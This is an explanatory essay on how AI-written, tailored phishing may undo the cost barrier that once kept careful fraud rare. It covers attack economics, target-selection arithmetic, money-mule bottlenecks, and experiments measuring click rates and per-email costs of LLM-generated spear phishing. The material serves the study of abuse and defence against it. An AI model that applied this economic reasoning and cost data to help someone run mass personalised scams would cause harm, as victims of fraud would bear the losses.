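# Harms once kept in check by a tradeoff between quality and scale

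## What was the tradeoff between quality and scale, and why did it protect people?

In many kinds of abuse, an attacker has to choose between reaching a lot of people crudely and reaching a few people carefully. In email fraud, for example, a criminal can send a message that opens "Dear customer" to ten million addresses, knowing that nearly everyone will delete it. Or the criminal can spend an afternoon finding out who does one person's accounts and what that person bought last month, then write them a convincing email. This email is far more likely to work, but every new victim takes another afternoon.

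Phishing is the bulk sending of deceptive messages that seek a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. The same tradeoff between quality and scale long limited the damage from propaganda, harassment, espionage and the abuse of courts. AI systems can now do much of the careful work cheaply, but it is hard to tell how far this has removed the limit.

The difference between the two emails lies in how their costs grow. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable when its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, a scalable attack satisfies

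C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

so that doubling the audience costs very little extra. Everything else is "non-scalable" in Herley's terms, with a cost that rises in proportion to N. That is a broad class. It includes, for example, reading someone's screen over their shoulder, because getting close to a million people costs a great deal more than getting close to one. It also includes the tailored attack, which is fitted to its target and used to need human work for each one.

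If the afternoon's research takes four hours, a thousand letters take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and a million letters take about two thousand years. Sending the "Dear customer" email to a million people instead of a thousand takes almost no extra work. Herley wrote that attacks involving knowledge of the target are "usually" non-scalable, which was a fair description when only people could gather and use that knowledge. Most of the argument about AI and abuse is over whether that description is still fair.

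### Why most people never met a careful attacker

Herley wanted to explain why most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them come to no regular harm. The traditional model of security can't explain this. In that model, one defender faces one determined attacker, who will try every available method until something works, so the defender has to block them all. Herley pointed out that not everyone can be in this situation, because about two billion people were online when he wrote and there were far fewer attackers. Even if there had been, say, two million attackers, users would have outnumbered them a thousand to one, and an attacker working full time would have had about two hours a year for each person.

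He concluded that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted". An attacker who wants money must, on average, earn more than the attack costs, which rules out many attacks that would be easy to carry out once. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, because people use such names as passwords, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

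Attackers often didn't tailor their messages even when they already had the information to do so. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) covers 180 incidents in which someone hijacked an email account inside an organisation and sent phishing messages from it. A hijacker can read the account's old correspondence and imitate it, but only 7% of the incidents contained targeted content. In the rest, the attackers sent generic messages, such as a notice about a shared document, that they could have reused almost unchanged at many organisations. The effort of tailoring may not be the whole explanation, since a generic message from a colleague's real account might work well enough.

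Ransomware, which encrypts the files on a victim's computer and demands payment to unlock them, follows the same pattern. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals favour it because nearly everyone wants their files back, so the same program works on every victim. A particular victim might pay much more to keep one photograph or email private, but to find it, a person used to have to read through the files on their computer, and nobody could do that for a million computers.

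The tradeoff protected ordinary people, most of whom were unaware of it, from attacks that took hours to prepare. It didn't protect banks, celebrities or government ministers, who were valuable enough targets to justify that time. Nor did it stop crude attacks, which reached everyone.

### A protection that nobody designed

The tradeoff is an example of an implicit safeguard, a protection that nobody designed and that exists only because a harmful act is expensive or laborious. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden explained how such safeguards protect privacy and how they fail. He called them "latent structural constraints".

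Surden argues that a law restrains people by making an act more burdensome, and that prices, social norms and physical obstacles do the same. Some obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence built to keep out trespassers, while others are by-products of the technology of the day. Paper court records, for example, were open to the public, and some contained social security numbers and financial details. To find these, a snoop had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for large files and search through thousands of pages. This was too much trouble for anyone to do widely or often, so people had something close to a legal right to be left alone. They lost that protection when searchable court documents appeared on public websites.

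Surden compares such a loss to the repeal of a law. Everyone can see that people have lost a right when legislators repeal a privacy statute, but a new technology can remove the same protection by making a behaviour easier, without anyone having decided to remove it. Officials are unlikely to foresee the loss, because they have no reason to think about an obstacle while it works. Surden also expects the change to be abrupt, because barriers of this kind tend to stop a behaviour almost entirely or hardly at all.

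The comparison with fraud and harassment is imperfect. Reading court files was legal, whereas fraud was already a crime, so the cost of careful fraud added to the protection the law gave. That cost may still have mattered a good deal, because laws deter, in Surden's account, through the chance of punishment, and a fraudster on another continent may reasonably think that chance is near zero. Cost limited litigation with less help from the law, since people are generally free to file a claim.

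Surden warns those who want the old barriers back that these barriers deterred useful acts as well as harmful ones. The price of a lawyer, for example, discouraged both nuisance suits and people with good claims but no money. He advises asking which barrier a technology lowers, which harmful acts that barrier had held back, and what else could restrain those acts without restraining the useful ones.

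What was scarce differed from one kind of abuse to another:

- In fraud it was the fraudster's hours: the "Nigerian prince" email goes out in bulk, but, as Herley noted, the criminal then has to manipulate by hand each person who answers.
- Influence operations, which are covert and coordinated attempts to shift opinion or behaviour, needed writers who could pass for members of the audience.
- A harasser needed persistence, because hounding one stranger for a year uses up a good part of the harasser's own year.
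- Spy agencies needed analysts, who could read or watch only a fraction of what the agency was able to collect.
- An abusive litigant needed lawyers, or else the patience to draft plausible filings alone.

### The forecast that AI would ease the tradeoff

People who worked on phishing noticed the possibility first. In 2016, Seymour and Tully's *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* set out to combine the reach of bulk phishing with the success rate of spear phishing. Their program picked out promising Twitter users, found a topic in their recent posts, and sent each of them a machine-written tweet with a link. In tests on 90 users, it succeeded between 30% and 66% of the time, compared with the 5% to 14% they cite for large bulk campaigns. The sample was small and the range very wide, and Twitter was an easy place to test the program because readers there were used to broken English.

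A year later, in *Community Targeted Phishing*, Giaretta and Dragoni (2017) imagined a middle ground between bulk and handmade email. Software would fill in templates for members of a community, such as scientists, using their colleagues' names and the titles of their papers. They conceded that a person would still have to work out how the community behaved and whom to leave out.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) seems to be the first general statement of this tradeoff, covering much more than phishing. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that automating the tasks behind cyberattacks "will alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks".

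Brundage and colleagues reasoned from two properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if adding computing power or making more copies lets it do the task many more times. Face recognition already had both properties, and could watch many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human analysts. Spear phishing did not yet have them, because skilled people had to choose the target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. Brundage and colleagues expected that if software took over enough of that work, more people would be able to carry out such attacks, perhaps even without speaking the victim's language. Attackers would also strike more often and go after targets who had not been worth the effort before.

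They also pointed to a psychological restraint, separate from money and time. Some people hold back from hurting others because they would have to face their victims, and automation puts the attacker at a greater distance.

This was a forecast about technology that the authors thought plausible within about five years, and it assumed that defenders would not adapt. They called mass spear phishing "currently infeasible". Seven years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attacker could still "either go deep, or go wide, but not both", though they expected that the new AI systems could change this. The prediction's age and simple reasoning do not establish when, or whether, it came true.

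### The technology, and three questions to ask about it

Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, revived the forecast. They are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and converse. An LLM on its own can write the tailored letter, but somebody still has to do the research, send the letter and deal with the reply.

An AI agent can do those jobs too. It is an LLM that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out multi-step tasks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a fraud, the agent might search for a person's employer, read the results, draft a message, send it, and answer any reply, each of which used to take up a criminal's time.

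A company that offers an LLM through its own website can watch for abuse and ban the people responsible. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can modify these models in unrestricted ways.

For each kind of abuse, there are three questions: whether AI can do the careful work, whether attackers use it for that, and whether the harm has changed. Each needs different evidence, but people often confuse them and treat a striking experiment as evidence of widespread crime. Experiments can settle whether AI is able to do the work. Investigations, AI companies' records and the traces criminals leave behind can show whether attackers use it. Measuring harm requires counting the money lost, opinions changed or people hurt, and comparing the result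 with what would have happened without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence and manipulation. According to the report, the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but there is still only limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

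Criminals don't always use a better method when they have one. The hijackers of 2019 could read their victims' email but mostly sent generic messages. A criminal whose crude method still makes money may see no need to improve it.

Inferring harm from use is no safer. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) draws on interviews with people whose job is to deal with online abuse. They said that generative AI had greatly increased the volume of harmful content, and the speed of producing it, in every area they covered. They see this material every day, so their testimony is good evidence of use. It is weaker evidence of harm, because filters may catch the extra messages and readers may ignore the ones that get through. Loss figures record harm but don't show whether AI was used. They can rise because more people bank online or more victims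 come forward, and a victim who reports a convincing letter usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote it.

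## When does it pay an attacker to tailor an attack?

In symbols, Herley's condition that an attack must pay for itself on average is

E{G} − C > 0

where C is the cost of an attempt and E{G} is the expected gain, averaged over all attempts, including the failures. Suppose one letter in a hundred brings in $1,000. The expected gain is $10 a letter, so if each letter takes $15 worth of work, the attacker loses money. C has to cover everything the attacker spends, including the search for people worth attacking and the work of turning a stolen password into cash.

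If attacks cost nothing, this condition wouldn't rule any of them out. Herley thinks people too readily treat cybercrime as nearly free. If it were, he argues, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

A scalable attack is more likely to pay as it grows, because the takings rise in proportion to the number of targets and the cost does not. With such an attack, Herley said in a talk covered in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), "you attack everyone as often as possible". A tailored attack takes separate effort for each target, so each target has to be worth that effort.

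### Why a more convincing message was not enough

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) worked out what it would take for careful attackers to earn as much as crude ones. An attack on N people brings in N × Y × V, where Y is the yield (the share of people who fall for it) and V is the average amount taken from each victim. A tailored attack reaches far fewer people for the same spending, so to earn as much it needs a higher yield, richer victims, or both.

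One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. Assuming it only broke even, an attacker working at the minimum wage and spending an hour on each target could reach 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the careful attacker's yield multiplied by value has to be about 900,000 times as high to break even.

Better writing alone was unlikely to achieve that. In an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, which Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for a personalised one. Herley concedes that spam yields are so low that attacks written by hand might conceivably match them. Pharmaceutical spam produced about eight sales per hundred million emails. At that rate, 350 million emails make 28 sales, and a person working by hand would need to make the same 28 sales from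 386 targets, or one in fourteen. But mass attackers also compete with each other and oversupply the market, which lowers the value of a stolen password or a hijacked computer, while an hour of careful work costs as much as before.

Careful attackers therefore had to look for people worth more than average. Herley says this works only if value is concentrated in a few people and visible enough for the attacker to identify them before spending an hour on them. Wealth and fame often meet both conditions. Herley puts the share of people in the United States with above-average wealth at under 2%. That seems too low to take literally, but his argument only requires the rich to be a small minority. Tailoring an attack to anyone else lowers the attacker's average return, however weak that person's passwords are.

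The spam figures also limit how much a mass attacker can afford to spend on personalising. Herley calculates that a 4.5-fold rise in yield would justify only about $0.00002 of extra cost per email. LLMs are still too expensive for that, since a tailored email in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cost between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate, at least a hundred times the limit. Using AI to personalise spam that sells pills therefore probably makes no sense. AI tailoring suits frauds whose victims are more common or lose much more.

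### Finding the few people worth attacking

A viable target is a person or organisation that would fall for an attack and yield more than the attack costs. Attackers can't see who is viable, so they have to guess from things they can see, such as a person's address, job and employer.

Herley treats this guess as a classification problem, like a medical test. Suppose a share d of the population is viable, and the attacker breaks even when a share T of attempts succeed. An attacker who picks people at random succeeds in a share d of attempts. If d is smaller than T, random attacks lose money, and the attacker needs some sign that is more common among viable people than among the rest.

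Two rates describe how well a sign works. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people whom the attacker correctly picks out. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people whom the attacker picks by mistake. In a population of N, the attacker then approaches d × tp × N viable people and (1 − d) × fp × N others. When d and T are both small, enough of these attempts succeed only if, approximately,

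tp / fp ≥ T / d

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must succeed. T/d is then 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500, so the attacker needs signs that are 500 times more common among viable people than among everyone else. In a city of a million, 100 people would be viable. If the attacker's method finds 50 of them, it can wrongly include no more than 950 of the other 999,900 residents, or fewer than one in a thousand.

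Few tests are near that good. Herley's example is mammograms, which have a true positive rate of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 6.5%, a ratio of 14.5. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio is about 8. Doctors reached these figures after decades of work, using huge numbers of known cases. An attacker looking for a rare kind of victim has hardly any known cases, and has to find victims to learn what they look like.

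An attacker who can't reliably tell who is worth attacking does best to approach only the likeliest prospects, so many profitable targets are never attacked. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives an example in which 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would each repay the cost of an attack a hundredfold. The most profitable strategy reaches only 80 of them, because looking for the rest would mean too many failed attacks.

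### What happens when an attempt becomes cheap

If an attempt costs C and a success brings in G, the break-even rate is T = C/G. The table below applies this formula using Herley's density of one viable person in 10,000. The other figures are invented, including the loss of $2,000 per victim.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even rate T | T/d | How well the attacker must sort people |
|---|---|---|---|
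| $100 | 1 in 20 | 500 | Far better than a mammogram does |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | Less well than a mammogram does |
| $0.03 | about 1 in 67,000 | 0.15 | Not at all |

At $100 an attempt, the attacker faces the near-impossible sorting problem in Herley's example. At $1, the attacker needs only a rough guide to who might be viable. At three cents, T is smaller than d, so attacking everyone is profitable. A million attempts cost $30,000, and the 100 victims among them lose $200,000 in total.

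An attacker takes an average of 20 cents per person approached ($2,000 divided by 10,000). If a tailored attack costs more than that per person, the attacker has to choose whom to target, and people who show no sign of being good targets are fairly safe. They lose that protection once the cost falls below 20 cents. The threshold depends on the size of the loss, so it would be five cents if each victim lost only $500.

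Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments, expects attackers to start targeting less wealthy people. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, he described how someone posing as a Bloomberg reporter had tried to get him onto a video call, probably to get him to install malware. He supposed that being a "rich tech professional" was enough to justify the attention in early 2026, and predicted that within six to twelve months anyone able to buy a $500 gift card might be worth it too. He offered no measurements to support this guess about how fast costs will fall.

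Cheap attempts also help small criminals survive bad luck. Herley points out that an attack can be profitable on average and still ruin someone with a limited budget. Suppose a victim brings in 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker expects about one victim per thousand attempts. There is a 37% chance that the first thousand attempts produce no victims. At $20 an attempt, the attacker has then lost $20,000 and cannot tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Herley concludes that attackers have to be much choosier than the break-even rate alone suggests. But at three cents an attempt, the same run of failures costs $30, so an attacker can afford to try many approaches and use the few successes to learn who is likely to fall for the next one.

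All of this assumes that three cents covers the whole attack. In many frauds, the first message is the cheapest part, and the larger costs come after someone replies.

### Why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria

The "Nigerian prince" email offers a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it out of the country, then asks for money to cover some expense. Scammers kept sending it even after it became a joke. On a website that collected such emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Since the story is invented, the sender could easily claim to be writing from somewhere else, such as Switzerland.

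According to Herley, the scammer has to deal with every reply by hand, and so wants to avoid people who will write back for two weeks and then become suspicious when asked for money. Gullibility is hard to observe, so the scammer uses an absurd email to get people to reveal it. The email puts off anyone who has heard of the scam, searches for it online or asks a sensible relative, and the few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

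In Herley's account, the email's main purpose is to put off the people who would not pay, who greatly outnumber those who would. He thinks a more believable message would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

The invented figures below show how this could happen, and what changes when replies become cheap to handle. Each victim again loses $2,000.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
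|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 50 |
| Takings | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $50 to handle | $15,000 | −$400,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $19,900 | $90,000 |

The plausible email produces 40 more victims, worth $80,000, but also 9,900 more conversations. It is more profitable only if each conversation costs less than about $8. More generally, a plausible opening is worth sending when the extra victims bring in more money than the extra replies cost to handle. If software can handle the conversations very cheaply, scammers no longer need to discourage replies, and we should expect them to send openings that sensible people would answer.

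Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, drew this conclusion soon after ChatGPT appeared. They thought that experiments on whether ChatGPT could write a better phishing email missed the main danger, because scams had always been limited by the labour of persuading people. With an LLM, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. They argued that many more people would fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for an email claiming to be from the king of Nigeria.

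LLMs sometimes make things up, but this matters less to a fraudster than to an honest business, because a fraudster can abandon a conversation that goes wrong and start another. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about automated hacking, where an error that makes 10% of attempts fail reduces the takings by only 10%.

Herley inferred the reason for the absurd emails from his model, not from asking scammers. They may also have kept copying an email that had worked before. The prediction is easier to test than the motive, because it concerns the openings scammers use once conversations with victims cost little money. There was some sign of this before LLMs. Schneier and Raghavan note that criminal groups in Asia kidnapped or indentured thousands of people and made them run scams, including some that built up a victim's trust over weeks or months. Forced labour made these long conversations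 less expensive, and the scams used friendlier and more believable stories than the prince's.

### Getting the money out

Criminals may already have more victims than they can take money from, which is a serious objection to any forecast based on the cost of reaching people. If so, making contact cheaper would lead to more stolen passwords but not necessarily more stolen money.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, make this objection for US bank accounts. Under the federal rule Regulation E, a customer is liable for at most $50 if a thief empties their account online, and most banks waive even that. Florêncio and Herley infer that emptying an account must be hard. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any dishonest customer could move their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund.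 Banks can afford to promise refunds only because they can usually reverse such transfers.

Thieves get round this by recruiting money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have found a work-from-home job. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, whose transfers can't be reversed. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account and refunds the victim. In effect, the thief has stolen $8,100 from the mule, and needed the victim's password only to make the arrangement look real.

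A mule is useful once or twice before the bank steps in, so thieves need a steady supply. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, those passwords alone would require some 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also quote an estimate by Cisco, a network equipment company, that stolen credentials could outnumber those the available mules can handle by as much as 10,000 to one.

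Prices on criminal markets suggest that stolen passwords are hard to turn into money. In one report, sellers asked $500 for passwords to accounts holding $10 million. Nobody would sell at that price if they could easily take the money themselves. But Florêncio and Herley warn that these were only asking prices from anonymous sellers, many of whom may have been cheating.

They compare the stolen passwords to a lake that drains through a narrow pipe of mules, and suggest that reducing the number of passwords stolen might not reduce the harm at all. By the same reasoning, AI could help attackers steal many more passwords without increasing the harm. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck, in which accounts and web traffic are cheap for attackers to obtain in bulk, but the channels for turning them into money are scarce and slow to expand. It cites work by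 Levchenko and colleagues, who found that a few banks processed the vast majority of purchases made through spam.

The cash-out limit fits into the T/d condition because people are not viable targets if the attacker can't keep their money. In the earlier example, an attempt cost three cents and attacking everyone was profitable. Now suppose banks recover the money from 19 victims in 20, and helpers take half of what remains. The attacker's average takings fall from 20 cents to half a cent for each person approached. The attack loses money again unless the attacker finds signs that are six times more common among viable people.

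Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to stolen passwords for consumer accounts in the United States, so it may not apply to tailored fraud more broadly. But they also found several cases in which banks recovered most of the money stolen from small businesses, which Regulation E does not cover. In one case, a company got back $1.8 million of the $2 million it lost.

The argument is weaker when the victim makes the payment. A mule is valuable because the mule authorises an irreversible transfer and so gives up the right to dispute it, and a victim who believes a fraudster's story can do the same. On Complex Systems, McKenzie described a woman whom scammers persuaded over the phone to withdraw $50,000, put it in a shoebox and hand it to a courier. He also explained that scammers often ask for gift cards or send people to Bitcoin machines because banks watch ordinary transfers more closely.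 Careful persuasion is therefore partly a way around the cash-out problem, and AI may make it cheaper.

Cryptocurrency has also made it easier since 2011 for attackers to collect their proceeds. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists it among the innovations that made ransomware successful, calling it a "cheap and scalable way to cash out profits". It works well for extortion because the victim buys the currency and sends it. It helps less with a stolen bank password, because the thief still has to get the money out of the bank.

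AI might also help recruit mules, since recruiters rely on telling people plausible stories. McKenzie said that criminals approach people they have already defrauded, pretend to be investigating the case, and offer them work moving money. An LLM could presumably hold many such conversations. But each mule still needs a bank account in a real person's name, and the bank will freeze it once complaints arrive.

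### Which terms AI changes

AI most clearly lowers C, the cost of an attempt. It can do the research and write the message, and if it can also sustain a conversation, it lowers the larger cost of follow-up. It may also raise d, because more people will fall for a believable approach than for an absurd one. An LLM could also sort targets better by reading what people post about themselves, although the attacker still needs some past victims to learn which details matter. Defenders could raise C again, for instance by charging a little for each attempt, or lower d by setting up decoys.

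G, the gain from a success, could rise or fall. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack simply as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They expect LLMs to raise the profit per victim by taking over the search through each person's files. In their test on a large collection of company emails, LLMs found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool. The LLMs cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

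However, competition can keep cheaper attacks from making individual criminals richer, even while the public receives more and better scams. If AI lowers one criminal's costs, it also lowers those of rivals who share the same pool of victims. Florêncio and Herley expected that pool to shrink as theft became common, because banks would strengthen their defences and users would grow warier. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found signs of this competition. Profits per unit were falling, and some romance scammers reported that AI chatbots were beating them to victims. The study also found that forum members were using generative AI, but it found little evidence that this was making a significant difference.

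AI does little to change a bank's power to reverse a transfer, the identity checks for opening an account, or the amount of money people have to lose. These limits apply only to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger or read a dissident's email has no cash to extract, and Herley observes that such attacks succeed as soon as the attacker gains access. Florêncio and Herley therefore thought it was good news that hackers had turned from sport to profit, since banks had centuries of practice in dealing with thieves, and people bent on destruction could do far more harm elsewhere.

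## How well do AI-tailored phishing emails work, and what do they cost?

In the earlier example, attacking everyone was profitable when each attempt cost three cents. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had AI write tailored phishing emails for about that much each. They sent the emails to the staff of a German university and measured the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link. Click rate is the usual measure in this research, though a click does not yet bring the attacker any money.

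Earlier work had mostly shown that an LLM could write such emails, not that anyone would believe them. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's models to write a different email to each of more than 600 British members of Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell concluded that attackers could now afford to tailor emails to many more people. But Hazell never sent the emails, and MPs are easier to research than most people, who don't have a Wikipedia page.

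### A test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues gave their software only email addresses. It searched the web for each one and found information about 4,010 of the 7,741 people. For 3,310 of them, small open-weight models picked out the relevant facts from the search results, summarised them in a profile, chose a plausible sender from a list and wrote an email, often a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. The researchers read every email before it went out and removed only four.

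Nearly everyone else received a generic email, either a password notice modelled on a common scam or a survey invitation that an LLM had written for the whole university. For a human comparison, a senior researcher who knew a lot about phishing wrote tailored emails to 100 people, chosen at random from those with some public information. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing each email.

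| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0% rate for AI is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of the emails delivered. The table puts all four on the same basis, which makes little difference. The paper also states that personalisation raised the click rate 2.74 times, but that figure seems to include the 99 emails the researcher wrote as well as the AI's.

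A bigger problem is that the groups differed. Only people with public information received tailored emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. People without public information clicked less, perhaps because more of their accounts were unused. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) drew a click. The click rate for AI-tailored emails was about 1.8 times as high, a difference still too large to be explained by chance.

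Seven minutes of the researcher's expert attention still produced much better results than the AI. With only 99 emails, the researcher's rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10%.

It is harder to judge how far the rates apply elsewhere. A week before the first email, the university told staff that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. This probably lowered all the rates. It may also have exaggerated the benefit of tailoring, since the password notice resembled the emails in earlier training exercises, and people who had been warned would recognise it more easily than a conference invitation. However, the AI's survey invitation did not resemble those training emails, and it did no better than the password notice.

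The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox. This may have made little difference, since Czybik and colleagues report that they ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's filtering systems, which flagged one.

### Why more information did not help

Czybik and colleagues found that, surprisingly, AI-tailored emails worked least well on people about whom the software had written long profiles. Recipients with short and medium profiles clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, but those with long profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails 5.5% of the time, so tailoring made almost no difference for them.

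The researchers suspect that the models lost focus when given long profiles, paraphrasing more and wandering off the subject, whereas emails based on short profiles kept to the one or two facts available. The evidence for this is thin. A typical email to the group with long profiles reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other groups, and such a small difference can hardly explain why the click rate halved. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles, such as established professors, already get many dubious conference invitations. That would make them distrust this kind of email without making them warier of a password notice.

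Other studies also suggest that additional personal details soon stop being useful to an attacker. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports that, in an experiment with 200 public Instagram accounts, an LLM learned most of what it could from about ten posts per person. Each email was full of names and places, but only one or two came from the person's real life, and the model had invented most of the rest. The researchers didn't send the emails, so they couldn't see whether the invented details would have exposed the emails as fake.

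In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of detail more directly. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had an LLM write each of them eight phishing emails. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's employer. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a colleague and a project they shared.

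Each extra level of detail made the emails more convincing by an average of only 2.4 points out of 100. The odds of people saying they would click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling between the least and the most detailed emails. Accurate details helped, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. Everyone in the survey knew that the emails were fake, so the answers show what people find believable, not what they would do with a real email. The participants had also supplied the details themselves, whereas an attacker would have to find out who works with whom and would sometimes get it wrong.

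If a little information is enough to write a convincing phishing email, obscurity protects people less than it used to. In the German test, the people most likely to click were those with only a little information about them online, and few attackers would have spent even seven minutes on them.

### Why other experiments report higher rates

The most widely repeated figures come from a smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for adapted ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected. On the face of it, AI had caught up with the experts, and people fell for its emails five times as often as in Germany.

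Recruitment explains much of the difference between the two studies. Heiding and colleagues found their participants through flyers and university mailing lists, and offered them a $5 gift card. The volunteers had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they expected messages from strangers, and nobody had told them to delete such messages. They had also stated where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. It produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. In the German study, the software had only an address to work from, and the staff had not volunteered.

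Each group also had only about 25 people, so one more click moves the rate by four percentage points, and the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. That is precise enough to rank the AI emails above spam, but not to conclude that they work as well as the experts' emails.

The tie is also doubtful because the experts didn't study each person, as the researcher in Germany did. They wrote one letter about a multidisciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group, adding only the recipient's name. The link in 11 of their 24 emails also accidentally extended over the text after it. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake helped, but they make the experts' 54% click rate an unreliable benchmark. The experiment suggests that AI can do as well as one good letter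 sent to a group of students and researchers, but it doesn't show that AI can match a person who has researched the recipient, which AI failed to do in the German test.

That may already be out of date. The German researchers used small models they could run themselves, and when they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it wrote better profiles. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models from 2024. They judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes, up from 25% a year earlier. All the models in both experiments were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and their successors are considerably more capable.

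An earlier experiment by Heiding and others, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), also suggests fast progress, though less clearly than it seems to. Among its 112 participants, 30% to 44% clicked on emails that GPT had written, and 69% to 79% clicked on emails that people had designed with a set of persuasion rules. The click rate for AI-written emails rose between the two studies, but the rate for expert-written emails fell by at least 15 points, which accounts for a good part of the narrowing of the gap.

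Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to test phishing emails on older people, whom fraudsters often target. Reporters had popular chatbots write several dozen emails, picked the nine that seemed most persuasive, and sent them to 108 volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and four of the nine emails drew no clicks. Reuters compared the result with a 5.8% rate from the security company Proofpoint, but that rate came from a different population: employees who received millions of test emails from their own companies. The Reuters test had no comparison group that received emails written by people, and the published examples, such as an offer of grocery discounts, were aimed at pensioners in general. The test therefore shows that chatbots can write a scam that some older people believe, but it didn't measure the value of tailoring.

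### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues give two different figures for the cost of their emails. Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for personalised emails to 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each. Their detailed account comes to about $120 for 4,010 emails, or just under three cents each. This includes $20 for web searches and about $100 for 50.5 hours on a graphics card, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The second figure is better because the paper shows how it was calculated, but it leaves out the cost of sending the emails and the time it took to build the software. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of research and writing at four cents per email with commercial models, and add a cent for sending.

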